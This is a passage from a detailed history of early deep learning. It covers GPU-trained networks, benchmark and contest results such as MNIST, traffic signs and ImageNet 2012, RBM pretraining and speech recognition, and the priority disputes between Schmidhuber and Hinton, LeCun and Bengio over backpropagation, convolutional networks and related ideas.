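Long training times only partly explain the gap in the literature. The smallest of the five networks would have taken about 39 days to train on an ordinary processor, and its 0.49% error rate already beat the 0.7% that Simard and colleagues had got from a plain perceptron in 2003. Bengio's group had spent three weeks on 40 processors training its language model, so 39 days on one machine was feasible. Cireşan and colleagues gave a second reason, which was that deep perceptrons had seemed no better than shallow ones because of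 the fading error signal. Few people would use a computer for weeks to train a network that they expected to fail.

Researchers had put neural networks on graphics cards before 2010. Dave Steinkraus, one of Simard's co-authors on the 2003 paper, did so with a two-layer perceptron in 2005, and Simard worked on a version for convolutional networks that came out in 2006. Until 2007 programmers had to express the calculation as a set of drawing operations, which was hard to write and debug, and the speedups were modest. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. By 2009 Sven Behnke's group in Germany had convolutional networks running about a hundred times faster on a card than on a processor. The IDSIA group's contribution was to train a plain network on a card until it stopped improving and report its score on a well-known benchmark.

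### How much was the record worth?

Cireşan and colleagues called their 0.35% error rate "significantly better" than the previous best, 0.39% for a pretrained convolutional network, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It is four digits in 10,000, about half a standard error by the rough calculation used for the scores of 2003. The 0.35% is also the best of five test scores, which makes the result look a little better than it is.

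Later work from the same laboratory shows how much of such a gap can be luck. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes five convolutional networks trained on the same digits that differed only in their random starting weights. Their error rates ranged from 0.29% to 0.50%, so the starting weights alone changed the result by up to 21 digits, five times the margin of the 2010 record.

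The evidence for improvement over other plain perceptrons is much stronger. The error rate fell from 0.7% in 2003 to 0.35%, which cut the mistakes from 70 to 35, a difference of more than three standard errors. A network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors had caught up with the best specialized designs.

### Hardware or method?

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They estimated that the computing power one euro could buy had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade. Their experiment couldn't properly test the conclusion, because it changed the network size, the training length and the deformations all at once and compared the result with other people's scores.

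In a follow-up paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained small perceptrons with a single hidden layer of 800 units, the size Simard had used.

| Perceptron | Training images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 hidden units | Original | 1.7% to 1.9% |
| 800 hidden units | Deformed | 0.6% to 0.7% |
| Five hidden layers, 12.11 million weights | Deformed | 0.35% |

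Deforming the images, a method from 2003, removed well over half of the mistakes. Making the network bigger, which required the graphics card, removed half of the rest. The group wrote that without deformed images, the biggest networks would have overfitted, memorizing the training digits instead of learning what the digits have in common. Deforming the images also added human knowledge about images to the training, as the shifted copies that improved SVMs had done.

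Network design still mattered. The convolutional networks in the 2012 paper had about 76,000 weights each, by a count from their published layout, and trained in about 14 hours. They averaged 0.44% error, coming close to the big perceptron with less than a hundredth of its weights and an eighth of its training time. Hardware let a crude design match a good one on digits, but that doesn't show that hardware matters more than design.

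For people who had given up on backpropagation, the important result was that it had trained a network of five hidden layers with no help except more examples and more time.

### Convolutional networks on the card

The group soon moved to convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, ran them 10 to 60 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor, with the biggest gains for the biggest networks. One pass through the NORB toy photographs took 35 minutes on the card and more than 35 hours without it. This speed made it practical to train the same network 100 times and report an average, which few earlier neural network researchers had the computing time to do.

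On MNIST, a convolutional network with seven hidden layers also had an error rate of 0.35%. On NORB the average was 2.53%, against 2.87% for the previous best system, a neural network from Behnke's group. Individual runs ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so here too a single lucky run could have made the result look much better. The result also depended on a first layer of fixed, hand-chosen filters that picked out contrast. Without that layer the error rate was 4.71%. The same kind of layer did not help on the other two benchmarks.

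The third benchmark, CIFAR-10, consists of tiny color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories with 5,000 training images each. The network misclassified 19.51% of the test images, compared with the previous best of 20.40%. Without shifting the training images by up to 5%, the error rate stayed near 29%. Even a convolutional network had to learn from examples that a slightly shifted object is the same object.

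### The contests of 2011

MNIST could no longer separate good systems from each other, and the group's next results came from contests that other people ran. Entrants in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark had to identify which of 43 types of road sign appeared in images cut from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. The organizers' paper, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011), describes the first stage, which took place online and drew more than 20 teams. IDSIA got 98.98% right, and LeCun and his student Pierre Sermanet got 98.97%, a difference of about one image. The third-place team used an SVM with HOG features and got 97.88%.

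This stage had two weaknesses. At first, teams could submit as often as they liked, and some in effect tuned on the test set by filling the leaderboard with small variations. Also, IDSIA's winning entry averaged a convolutional network with a perceptron that used the organizers' ready-made HOG features, so hand-designed features played a small part in the win.

The final, held at a neural network conference that summer, used 12,630 new images. IDSIA dropped the HOG perceptron and entered a committee of 25 convolutional networks that took about 50 hours to train. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reported the results together with those of human volunteers.

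| Entrant | Correct |
|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks, IDSIA | 99.46% |
| Best person | 99.22% |
| Average person | 98.84% |
| Convolutional network, Sermanet and LeCun | 98.31% |
| Random forest (a vote of 500 decision trees) on HOG features | 96.14% |
| Simple linear classifier on HOG features | 95.68% |

The differences between the machines were far too large to be due to chance, and the committee's lead over the best person was also statistically significant. The average person made about twice as many mistakes as the committee, which matches the 2012 paper's claim that the networks beat humans by a factor of two. The best person made only about 1.4 times as many.

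The comparison with humans was also limited. People saw isolated, often blurred cutouts, some only 15 pixels wide, and made most of their mistakes on the digits of small speed-limit signs. The best person made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels. More than 15% of the committee's mistakes came from a single overexposed right-of-way sign whose shape a driver would recognize. Neither the people nor the networks had to find the signs in a street scene. Still, the contest was blind and used photographs taken outdoors, and the networks beat HOG by a wide margin. The system that later passed IDSIA's on the benchmark's leaderboard, kept by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, is also a convolutional network and scored 99.71%.

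The other contest was in Chinese handwriting. Eight groups submitted 25 systems for four tasks, and the organizers scored them on unreleased data (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011, *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition*). The best system for single scanned characters identified 92.18% of them correctly. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) identify this system as IDSIA's convolutional network and add that every entry in the previous contest, in 2010, had used traditional methods.

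Chinese characters are a harder test than digits because there are so many of them. A public collection that the IDSIA group also used covers 3,755 characters, with about 240 training examples each and nearly a million images in all. The network misread 6.5% of the scanned characters in this collection, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. Training would have taken more than a year on an ordinary processor. The result complicates the idea that networks need thousands of examples per category, though images of handwriting vary much less than photographs do. Cireşan and Schmidhuber (2013), in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification*, later described their improved results on the contest data as approaching human performance.

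### Committees, and the end of MNIST

A committee averages the outputs of several networks, which helps when they make different mistakes. In March 2011 the IDSIA group trained six more copies of its big perceptron, each on digits squeezed or stretched to a different width. The seven networks individually misread between 0.35% and 0.52% of the test digits, but the committee misread only 0.31%. In 2012 the group's committee of 35 small convolutional networks reached 0.23%, close to AT&T's estimate of about 0.2% for humans. Some of the 23 remaining mistakes were on digits with broken strokes or wrong labels, so there was almost no room for improvement.

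The same paper had a result that vision researchers had more reason to care about. On CIFAR-10, a committee of eight networks cut the error rate to 11.21%, from a previous published best of 18.50%. This was a much larger gap than the four digits of 2010, and the images were photographs, though only thumbnails in ten categories. The paper appeared in 2012 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference where SIFT and HOG had been the standard tools for years.

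## What changed most researchers' minds between 2009 and 2012?

Many speech engineers had already changed their minds about neural networks by the time the IDSIA group presented its results on photographs at CVPR in 2012. Pretraining had led them to deep networks, though the IDSIA group had trained networks to read digits without it.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, without labels. The method gave every layer useful weights before backpropagation started, so the fading error signal did less harm. Its building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of inputs and a layer of features. Every input connects to every feature, but there are no connections within a layer. If the inputs and features can only be on (1) or off (0), training repeats four steps:

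1. For each example, the program switches on feature j with probability σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ). Here vᵢ is input i, wᵢⱼ is its connection to the feature, bⱼ is a constant and σ is the S-shaped function used in LSTM gates.
2. It runs the same kind of calculation backward, from the features to the inputs, which produces a reconstruction of the example.
3. It computes the features again, this time from the reconstruction.
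4. It changes each weight by η(p − q), where p is how often input i and feature j are on together for real examples and q is how often they are on together for reconstructions.

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the weight grows by 0.3η, and the pair will be on together more often in later reconstructions. After the layer finishes learning, the program freezes it and uses its features as the inputs of the next machine. The resulting stack is called a deep belief network. In most later work, the program then added an output layer and used labeled data and backpropagation to adjust all the weights.

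On MNIST the 2006 network had a 1.25% error rate, compared with 1.4% for the best SVM that also made no use of pixel layout. The gap was 15 images, small enough to be due to chance. The paper attracted attention instead because it showed a deep network learning well and gave a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, each added layer could improve the model. Bengio's and LeCun's groups soon developed their own versions, but most computer vision researchers took little notice. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley who was then a skeptic, recalled that such work had little success on the benchmarks his field cared about.

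### Phones, then telephone calls

Speech was the first large field where pretrained networks beat the standard systems. Hinton's students kept the hybrid design of the 1990s but gave its network many more layers. They started with TIMIT, a collection of short sentences read aloud, in which experts had labelled every phone, or speech sound. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture, *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2*, the network had three to eight hidden layers of 1,024 to 3,072 units and 183 outputs, three states for each of 61 phones.

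In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton reported in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* that deep belief networks consistently did better than other methods. Their best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, compared with about 24.4% for the best earlier system, so it made roughly 6% fewer errors. Lee and Lee (2011) called the 23.0% rate remarkable in *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition*. In 2010 Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reduced the rate to 20.5% with a refined version, described in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*.

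TIMIT is a small test of clear, read speech, so engineers could reasonably wait for a result on word recognition. That result came from Microsoft, where Dahl worked with the company's speech group. The main change was that the network estimated context-dependent states directly, whereas most hybrids of the 1990s had estimated plain phones. Similar contexts shared a state to keep the number of states manageable.

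Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) tested a neural network on spoken queries to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, counting a query as wrong if the system got any word wrong. The network got 5.8 percentage points more queries right than the stronger of two conventional systems and made 16.0% fewer errors. These figures imply that the conventional system got about 36% of queries wrong and the network about 30%.

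Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, then applied deep networks to telephone conversations from the Switchboard benchmark. They trained networks with up to nine hidden layers and over 9,000 states on more than 300 hours of calls. The word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. On four other sets of recordings less similar to the training data, the network made 22% to 28% fewer errors.

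Both Switchboard figures come from a single pass through each recording with no adjustment to the speaker. The strongest conventional systems did make such adjustments, so the network's margin over them was smaller. But *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) points out that most of these adjustments need several rounds of decoding, and that some work well only with plenty of speech from the same person, which makes them unsuitable for short voice searches. The network was therefore most useful in the products that companies wanted to build.

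The gain on Switchboard was about twice the gain on Bing, which had only tens of hours of training data. LeCun's group had predicted in 1998 that networks would benefit more as databases grew. The speech results fit that prediction but don't prove it, because the two tests used different kinds of speech and counted errors differently.

Industrial laboratories switched to deep networks quickly. In November 2012, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared views of research groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It reported that deep networks had beaten the standard models on a variety of benchmarks, "sometimes by a large margin". Google put a deep network into Android's voice search that same year. By 2013 deep networks had cut errors on Switchboard by more than 40%, which Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent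 Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called arguably the largest gain from a single technology in speech recognition.

Switching to neural networks also required few changes, because a laboratory could keep its dictionary, language model and search program and replace only the acoustic model. Hinton's group had made the computation practical by training on graphics cards. According to Understanding AI, Hinton wrote to Nvidia after presenting the speech results in 2009, saying that he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards and asking for a free one, but the company refused.

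### The ImageNet contest of 2012

Ilya Sutskever, another of Hinton's students, had the idea of entering ImageNet because he believed that networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try it. Krizhevsky had already written a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and used it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that Krizhevsky extended the program to use several cards, ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. The team entered the contest as SuperVision, but people later named the network AlexNet after Krizhevsky.

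Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. It took the raw colors of a 224 by 224 pixel patch and gave a probability for each of 1,000 categories. They trained it with about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between the two.

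They credited several design choices:

- **Rectified units.** Each unit's output was max(0, x) instead of tanh(x). At x = 3, tanh is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.01, so almost none of the error signal gets through. The slope of max(0, x) there is 1. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network with rectified units reached the same training error six times faster.
- **Shifted and mirrored images.** The program cut a random patch from each 256-by-256 image and sometimes flipped it, which gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every picture. Without this, the network overfitted badly.
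- **Dropout.** In two of the fully connected layers, the program switched off each unit with probability 0.5 every time it showed the network an image, so no unit could rely on particular others. At test time it used all the units and halved their outputs.

None of these involved layer-by-layer pretraining, which had brought researchers back to deep networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out of the network that won over the vision community to keep their experiments simple, although they still expected it to help.

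The official results from ImageNet (2012) confirm the paper's error rates and show which of them are comparable. Entrants could again name five categories for each picture.

| System | Training images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Supplied | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | Supplied | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks | Supplied, plus about 15 million others from ImageNet | 15.3% |
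| Best rival, University of Tokyo | Supplied | 26.2% |

The usual comparison of error rates, 15.3% against 26.2%, uses a winning entry trained on extra data. Without that data the gap was still nearly ten points, and a single network would have won by eight. The organizers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gives 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for the five networks and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo, so chance can't explain the gap. The network's error rates on the hidden test images were within 0.1 points of those on the images used for checking progress, so a year of adjustments had not noticeably overfitted it to the latter.

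All five rival teams used hand-designed features such as SIFT. The Xerox and INRIA team reported that better training had improved its results by about two points over its approach from the previous year. SuperVision also won the contest's second task, which required drawing a box around the object, with an error rate of 34.2% compared with Oxford's 50.0%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested their network on the images from the 2010 contest. Its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published since. The labelled photographs had therefore been available for two years before anyone published a test showing what a deep network could do with them.

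### How opinion turned

Before the contest, using neural networks was still a disadvantage in computer vision. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They favored neural networks and were writing after their approach had won, but people on the other side remember the mood in much the same way. Li, who ran the contest, wrote that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Malik had told Hinton that he would have to show results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used.

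Krizhevsky presented the result to a full room in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up and called it proof, but according to Hsu, veteran vision researchers weren't convinced. Malik, who was there, remembered that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how far the result would generalize. They asked whether other groups could repeat it and whether it would work for finding objects within a scene. They also raised the old objection about non-convexity, asking what guaranteed that a method that only moves downhill would find a good solution.

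Experiments over the next year or two settled the practical questions. Ross Girshick, working with Malik and others at Berkeley, adapted Krizhevsky's network to detect objects and got the best results on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark where hand-designed parts models had led. Researchers stopped waiting for the missing guarantee, which nobody had supplied.

The contest's entry lists are better evidence of the change than memories because they recorded it as it happened. In 2012, one of the six teams used a deep network. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the organizers reported that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used them. The organizers gave no exact percentages, but their 2013 table lists 18 classification teams, nine of which beat the 16.4% error rate that had won the year before.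 The teams that had lost in 2012 were among those that improved.

| Team | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

Oxford entered Fisher vectors and SVMs in 2012, and two years later it came second with networks of up to 19 layers. But hand-designed features did not disappear at once. Amsterdam won the 2013 object detection task with hand-designed color descriptors and used a network only to adjust the scores.

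### Why these results and not the earlier ones?

A bigger margin is the obvious explanation, but the figures don't support it.

| Result | Network's error rate | Rival's error rate | Fewer errors | Who set the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank checks, 1995 | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Firms equipping banks |
| MNIST, 2003 | 0.42% | 0.42% (Hitachi's SVM) | None | Neural network and SVM researchers |
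| NORB toys, plain backgrounds, 2004 | 6.6% | 12.6% (SVM on pixels) | 48% | LeCun's own group |
| French handwritten words, 2009 | 9.0% | 16.8% (UPV) | 46% | Handwriting specialists |
| Traffic signs, 2011 | 0.54% | 3.86% (HOG features) | 86% | A research group in Bochum |
| Switchboard, 2011 | 18.5% | 27.4% (conventional system) | 33% | US government speech program |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% (Fisher vectors) | 37% | Vision researchers |

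Three earlier margins were larger in relative terms than the one on ImageNet, but only the last two results beat systems the skeptics had built, on tests the skeptics used to measure their own progress. The NORB result met neither condition. The handwriting and traffic-sign contests had independent organizers, but vision researchers did not judge their own work by them.

Researchers also gave more weight to results on tasks they considered hard. The average person could already read about 99% of the traffic signs correctly, and existing systems made almost no errors on MNIST. But Yu, Seide and Li (2012) called telephone speech a "difficult benchmarking task", and the best hand-designed systems had stopped improving on ImageNet.

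Outsiders could also verify the ImageNet result, which had been impossible with the check reader. Krizhevsky posted his code online, the training images were available to contestants, and the code ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Anyone who left Florence unconvinced could train a similar network in about a week.

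## Who deserves credit for the early results?

Once deep networks had succeeded in speech and vision, researchers began to argue over who had produced the ideas behind them. Most of the complaints came from Schmidhuber, whose group had developed LSTM, won the handwriting contests of 2009 and set records in 2010 and 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards. His main targets were Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who published a review article called "Deep Learning" in *Nature* in 2015. Schmidhuber is a party to these disputes and has also collected more documents about them than anyone else. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he conceded that his writing the history might look like a conflict of interest, because it meant giving his own team a prominent place.

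Schmidhuber attacked the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton within weeks. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), titled after the three men's joking name for themselves, he wrote that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it. LeCun put more weight on making an idea work in his reply, which the Chinese article *深度学习大神也撕逼?* reprints in English. He compared the case to the Wright brothers. Several airplanes had left the ground before 1903, but the Wrights get most of the credit because theirs was the first that a pilot could fully control.

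The two men were partly answering different questions. Publishing an idea first, showing that it works and persuading other people to use it are separate achievements, and judging by the documents, different people usually deserve credit for each.

| Idea | Published it first | Showed it working | Persuaded others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, for neural networks | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | The same three, for about a decade |
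| Convolutional networks | Fukushima, 1979 | Waibel on speech, LeCun on images | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012 |
| Learning in many layers | Ivakhnenko and Lapa, 1965 | Ivakhnenko, by 1971 | Hinton's group, from 2006 |
| Memory over long sequences | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997 | Graves and Schmidhuber, by 2009 | Graves, at first among handwriting specialists |
| Convolutional networks on graphics cards | Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006 | Cireşan's group, 2011 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012 |

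### Backpropagation

Backpropagation uses the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676, but it is valuable because of the order in which it does the calculation. One could find how each of LeNet-5's 60,000 weights affects the error by changing one weight slightly at a time and running the network again, which would take 60,000 runs. Backpropagation finds all 60,000 effects with one run forward and one backward, and the backward run takes about as much computation as the forward one. The question of credit is who first published this faster method.

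Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the method now called backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis, with computer code. A computer rounds the result of every step in a long calculation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each small error changes the final answer. Finding how much each weight changes a network's error is the same mathematical problem, but Schmidhuber's 2014 post *Who invented backpropagation?* acknowledges that the thesis does not refer to neural networks. In the early 1960s, control theorists such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson had already used less general methods to pass similar information backward through the stages of a system.

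Paul Werbos connected backpropagation to neural networks. Liu writes in an independent essay on its history that Werbos worked out the method in 1971 but could not publish it until about 1982. His 1974 Harvard thesis contains a short discussion of networks. David Parker and LeCun each found the method independently and described it in 1985, LeCun in a French conference paper. According to Hinton, he, Rumelhart and Williams found it in 1981, dropped it when their first trial went badly, and returned to it in 1985. Their 1986 paper showed that hidden units could learn useful features.

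Hinton has conceded that others invented backpropagation first. In 2020 Schmidhuber criticized Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize for crediting him with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he said had made it popular. Analytics India Magazine adds that he thought a public debate with Schmidhuber about academic credit was unwise.

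Schmidhuber is therefore right about who published first, and Hinton and his co-authors have the best claim to the demonstration. Schmidhuber nearly grants this. In 2022 he described the 1986 work as an experimental analysis showing that the known method "can yield useful internal representations". He added that computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper since 1970, which also explains why the demonstration would have been hard to run in Linnainmaa's day.

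He overstates his complaint that the researchers who published the 1980s papers did not cite earlier work even in later surveys. By his own account, the *Nature* review cited Werbos's thesis, although it left out Linnainmaa. Liu grants Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity" because his thesis was in Finnish and his 1976 paper in English had no effect on neural network research. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus defends Werbos by comparing him to Newton, whose discoveries Voltaire publicized on the Continent but did not make.

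### Convolutional networks

In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima, working at Japan's public broadcaster, designed the neocognitron, the first network with the layout of a modern convolutional network. He based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex, where some cells respond to an edge at one exact place and others respond to the same edge anywhere nearby. The neocognitron likewise alternates two kinds of layer. In one, copies of the same feature detector cover every position of the image. In the other, each unit responds if any detector in a small neighborhood does. LeNet-5's layers follow the same plan, but Fukushima did not use backpropagation. The version that learned without labels strengthened the connections of whichever detector responded most strongly to a pattern.

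In 1987 Alex Waibel combined shared weights with backpropagation to recognize speech. His time-delay network applied the same weights at every moment of a recording. His group reported that it identified the Japanese sounds *b*, *d* and *g* correctly 98.5% of the time, against 93.7% for the group's best hidden Markov model, so the network made about a quarter as many errors. In 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues in Japan trained a network with shared weights on images of characters. They described it at a Japanese physics conference and published an English account in 1990. Both networks came before LeCun's 1989 zip-code network.

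Schmidhuber's account of this sequence has changed. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he credited LeCun's group with applying backpropagation to Fukushima's layers, called the combination essential to many winning systems, and mentioned neither Waibel nor Zhang. By 2022 he credited Waibel with the combination and wrote that LeCun's team had "contributed improvements" since 1989. He also revised his history of max-pooling, the step in which a network keeps only the largest value in each small block. In 2015 he named Juan Weng as its pioneer, but in 2022 he dated a Japanese group's work on it to two or three years before Weng's.

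Schmidhuber's changes to his list don't discredit him, because a historian should revise when he finds older papers. But the changes show that an older document can overturn a claim to be first.

LeCun wrote that answering these points one by one would be pointless, and that convolutional networks, like backpropagation, seem obvious only in hindsight. Going by the documents, Fukushima designed the layout, and Waibel was the first to train shared weights with backpropagation and beat a standard method. LeCun's group got the two-dimensional version to read real mail and then bank checks. "Improvements" is a poor description of that work, since nobody else had a network of this kind in commercial use on such a scale.

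### Many layers and long sequences

Schmidhuber calls it misleading to say that neural network research stopped after Minsky and Papert's book and resumed only in the 1980s. In 1965, four years before the book, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, had published a way to train networks with any number of layers:

1. Each unit in a new layer takes two outputs from the layer below, a and b, and computes w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄a² + w₅b².
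2. The program fits the six weights of each unit by regression, so that the unit's output comes as close as possible to the right answer.
3. It tests the units on separate data and discards the poor ones.
4. It adds another layer in the same way and stops when the error on the separate data no longer falls.

A 1971 paper described a network of this kind with eight layers. In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari had proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, and his student Saito ran an experiment in which a network with two trainable layers learned a task that a single-layer network could not. LeCun's statement that nobody demonstrated a working version before the mid-1980s is right about backpropagation, which he was discussing, but these earlier results show that it is too broad for multilayer learning in general. He did not mention Ivakhnenko or Amari in his reply.

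Ivakhnenko's work may matter less for the period after 1995. His method freezes each layer before adding the next, so an error at the output never improves the features in earlier layers. His networks were therefore not evidence for or against the view of the 1990s doubters, who thought that backpropagation could not train many layers.

The least contested claim in the dispute is that Sepp Hochreiter was the first to identify the fading error signal. He identified and analyzed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, which Schmidhuber supervised. The thesis was in German, and English readers mostly learned of the problem through a 1994 paper by Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi. In 2001 Hochreiter, Bengio, Frasconi and Schmidhuber published a joint chapter on it.

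Schmidhuber also claims priority for pretraining without labels. His 1991 system was a stack of recurrent networks. The bottom network learned to predict its next input and passed on only the inputs it had failed to predict. If the input is English text, a network that has learned that *u* follows *q* need not pass on the *u*, so the next network receives a shorter sequence with the same information. After this compression, ordinary training with labels could handle sequences that had been too long for it. In a 1993 experiment, the error signal had to reach back through 1,200 steps.

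Schmidhuber says that Hinton's 2006 pretraining was "very similar in spirit and justification" to his own earlier method. The comparison is fair, since both methods train one level at a time without labels and then fine-tune with labels. But Schmidhuber's method compresses sequences, while Hinton's learns to reconstruct fixed-size inputs. In 2013, Schmidhuber had already acknowledged Hinton's role in persuading others, writing that the 2006 work "helped to arouse interest" in deep networks.

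The argument has since moved on to newer networks. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) discusses the design of ResNet, the Microsoft network that won ImageNet in 2015. He calls the ResNet paper the most cited scientific article of the century. His case starts from LSTM. If a memory cell's forget and input gates both stay at 1, its new state is the old state plus the new content. A ResNet layer likewise adds new content to the output of the layer below.

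Schmidhuber's group published the Highway Network, which used gated skip connections between layers, in May 2015, seven months before ResNet. ResNet's designers cited it but called it concurrent work. The order of publication supports Schmidhuber's claim to credit, but other people adopted ResNet, the simpler version without gates.

akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, reaches a similar view of another claim, that Schmidhuber's work of 1991 anticipated the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He accepts that the early papers contained related ideas, and holds that the 2017 Transformer paper did "something different and also important" by assembling a combination that worked on large amounts of real text.

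### The first wins on graphics cards

Schmidhuber's group won four image contests with convolutional networks before ImageNet 2012. The tasks were recognizing Chinese characters, recognizing traffic signs, tracing nerve cells in microscope images (March 2012), and finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue (September 2012). In 2013 Schmidhuber wrote that Hinton's group in Toronto had adopted these networks, and in 2015 he called AlexNet "very similar" to his group's 2011 system.

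The designs did have a lot in common. Both groups used convolutional layers and max-pooling, trained on graphics cards with backpropagation alone, and enlarged their training sets by altering the images. AlexNet differed in its rectified units, its use of dropout and its size. Schmidhuber finds older versions of rectified units in Fukushima's work from 1969 and of dropout in Stephen Hanson's from 1990. Krizhevsky and his co-authors cited two papers by Cireşan's group and described their own two-card layout as "somewhat similar" to its network. But Krizhevsky had written his own program, so the documents don't fully support the word "adopted".

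Schmidhuber also criticized the *Nature* review for leaving out Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung, who ran a neural network on a graphics card in 2004. When he, Cireşan and their colleagues listed their own forerunners in 2010, they named no work from before 2005.

The main disagreement is over whether researchers paid attention to the early results. The *Nature* review said that mainstream researchers in vision and machine learning had largely forsaken convolutional networks until ImageNet 2012. Schmidhuber objected that his group's win at the traffic-sign contest was highly visible. LeCun answered that he had seen "countless ConvNet papers rejected, published and ignored" for more than 15 years, and that the successes before 2012 had not set off a revolution.

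The ImageNet entry lists support LeCun's view, and the audience at the traffic-sign final were neural network researchers who needed little persuading. So although Cireşan's group was the first to show that convolutional networks on graphics cards could win contests, the Toronto group changed vision researchers' minds.

### The prizes

The prize committees' wording mixes these achievements, so both sides can cite it in support. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award. *Deep Learning for AI*, their prize lecture, says they received it for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Schmidhuber responded with a long critique of the award and the lecture, arguing that the laureates had republished older methods without credit. Much of his evidence concerns who published first, while the citation is mostly about making neural networks important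 to computing. But his group can claim some credit for that too, because its LSTM was in wide commercial use by the time of the award.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Scientific American, *Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded for Breakthroughs in Machine Learning*, 2024). The prize recognized Hopfield's networks and Hinton's Boltzmann machines, the basis for the restricted version he used for pretraining (Demming, *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that critics, including Schmidhuber, thought the prize overlooked Werbos and Amari.

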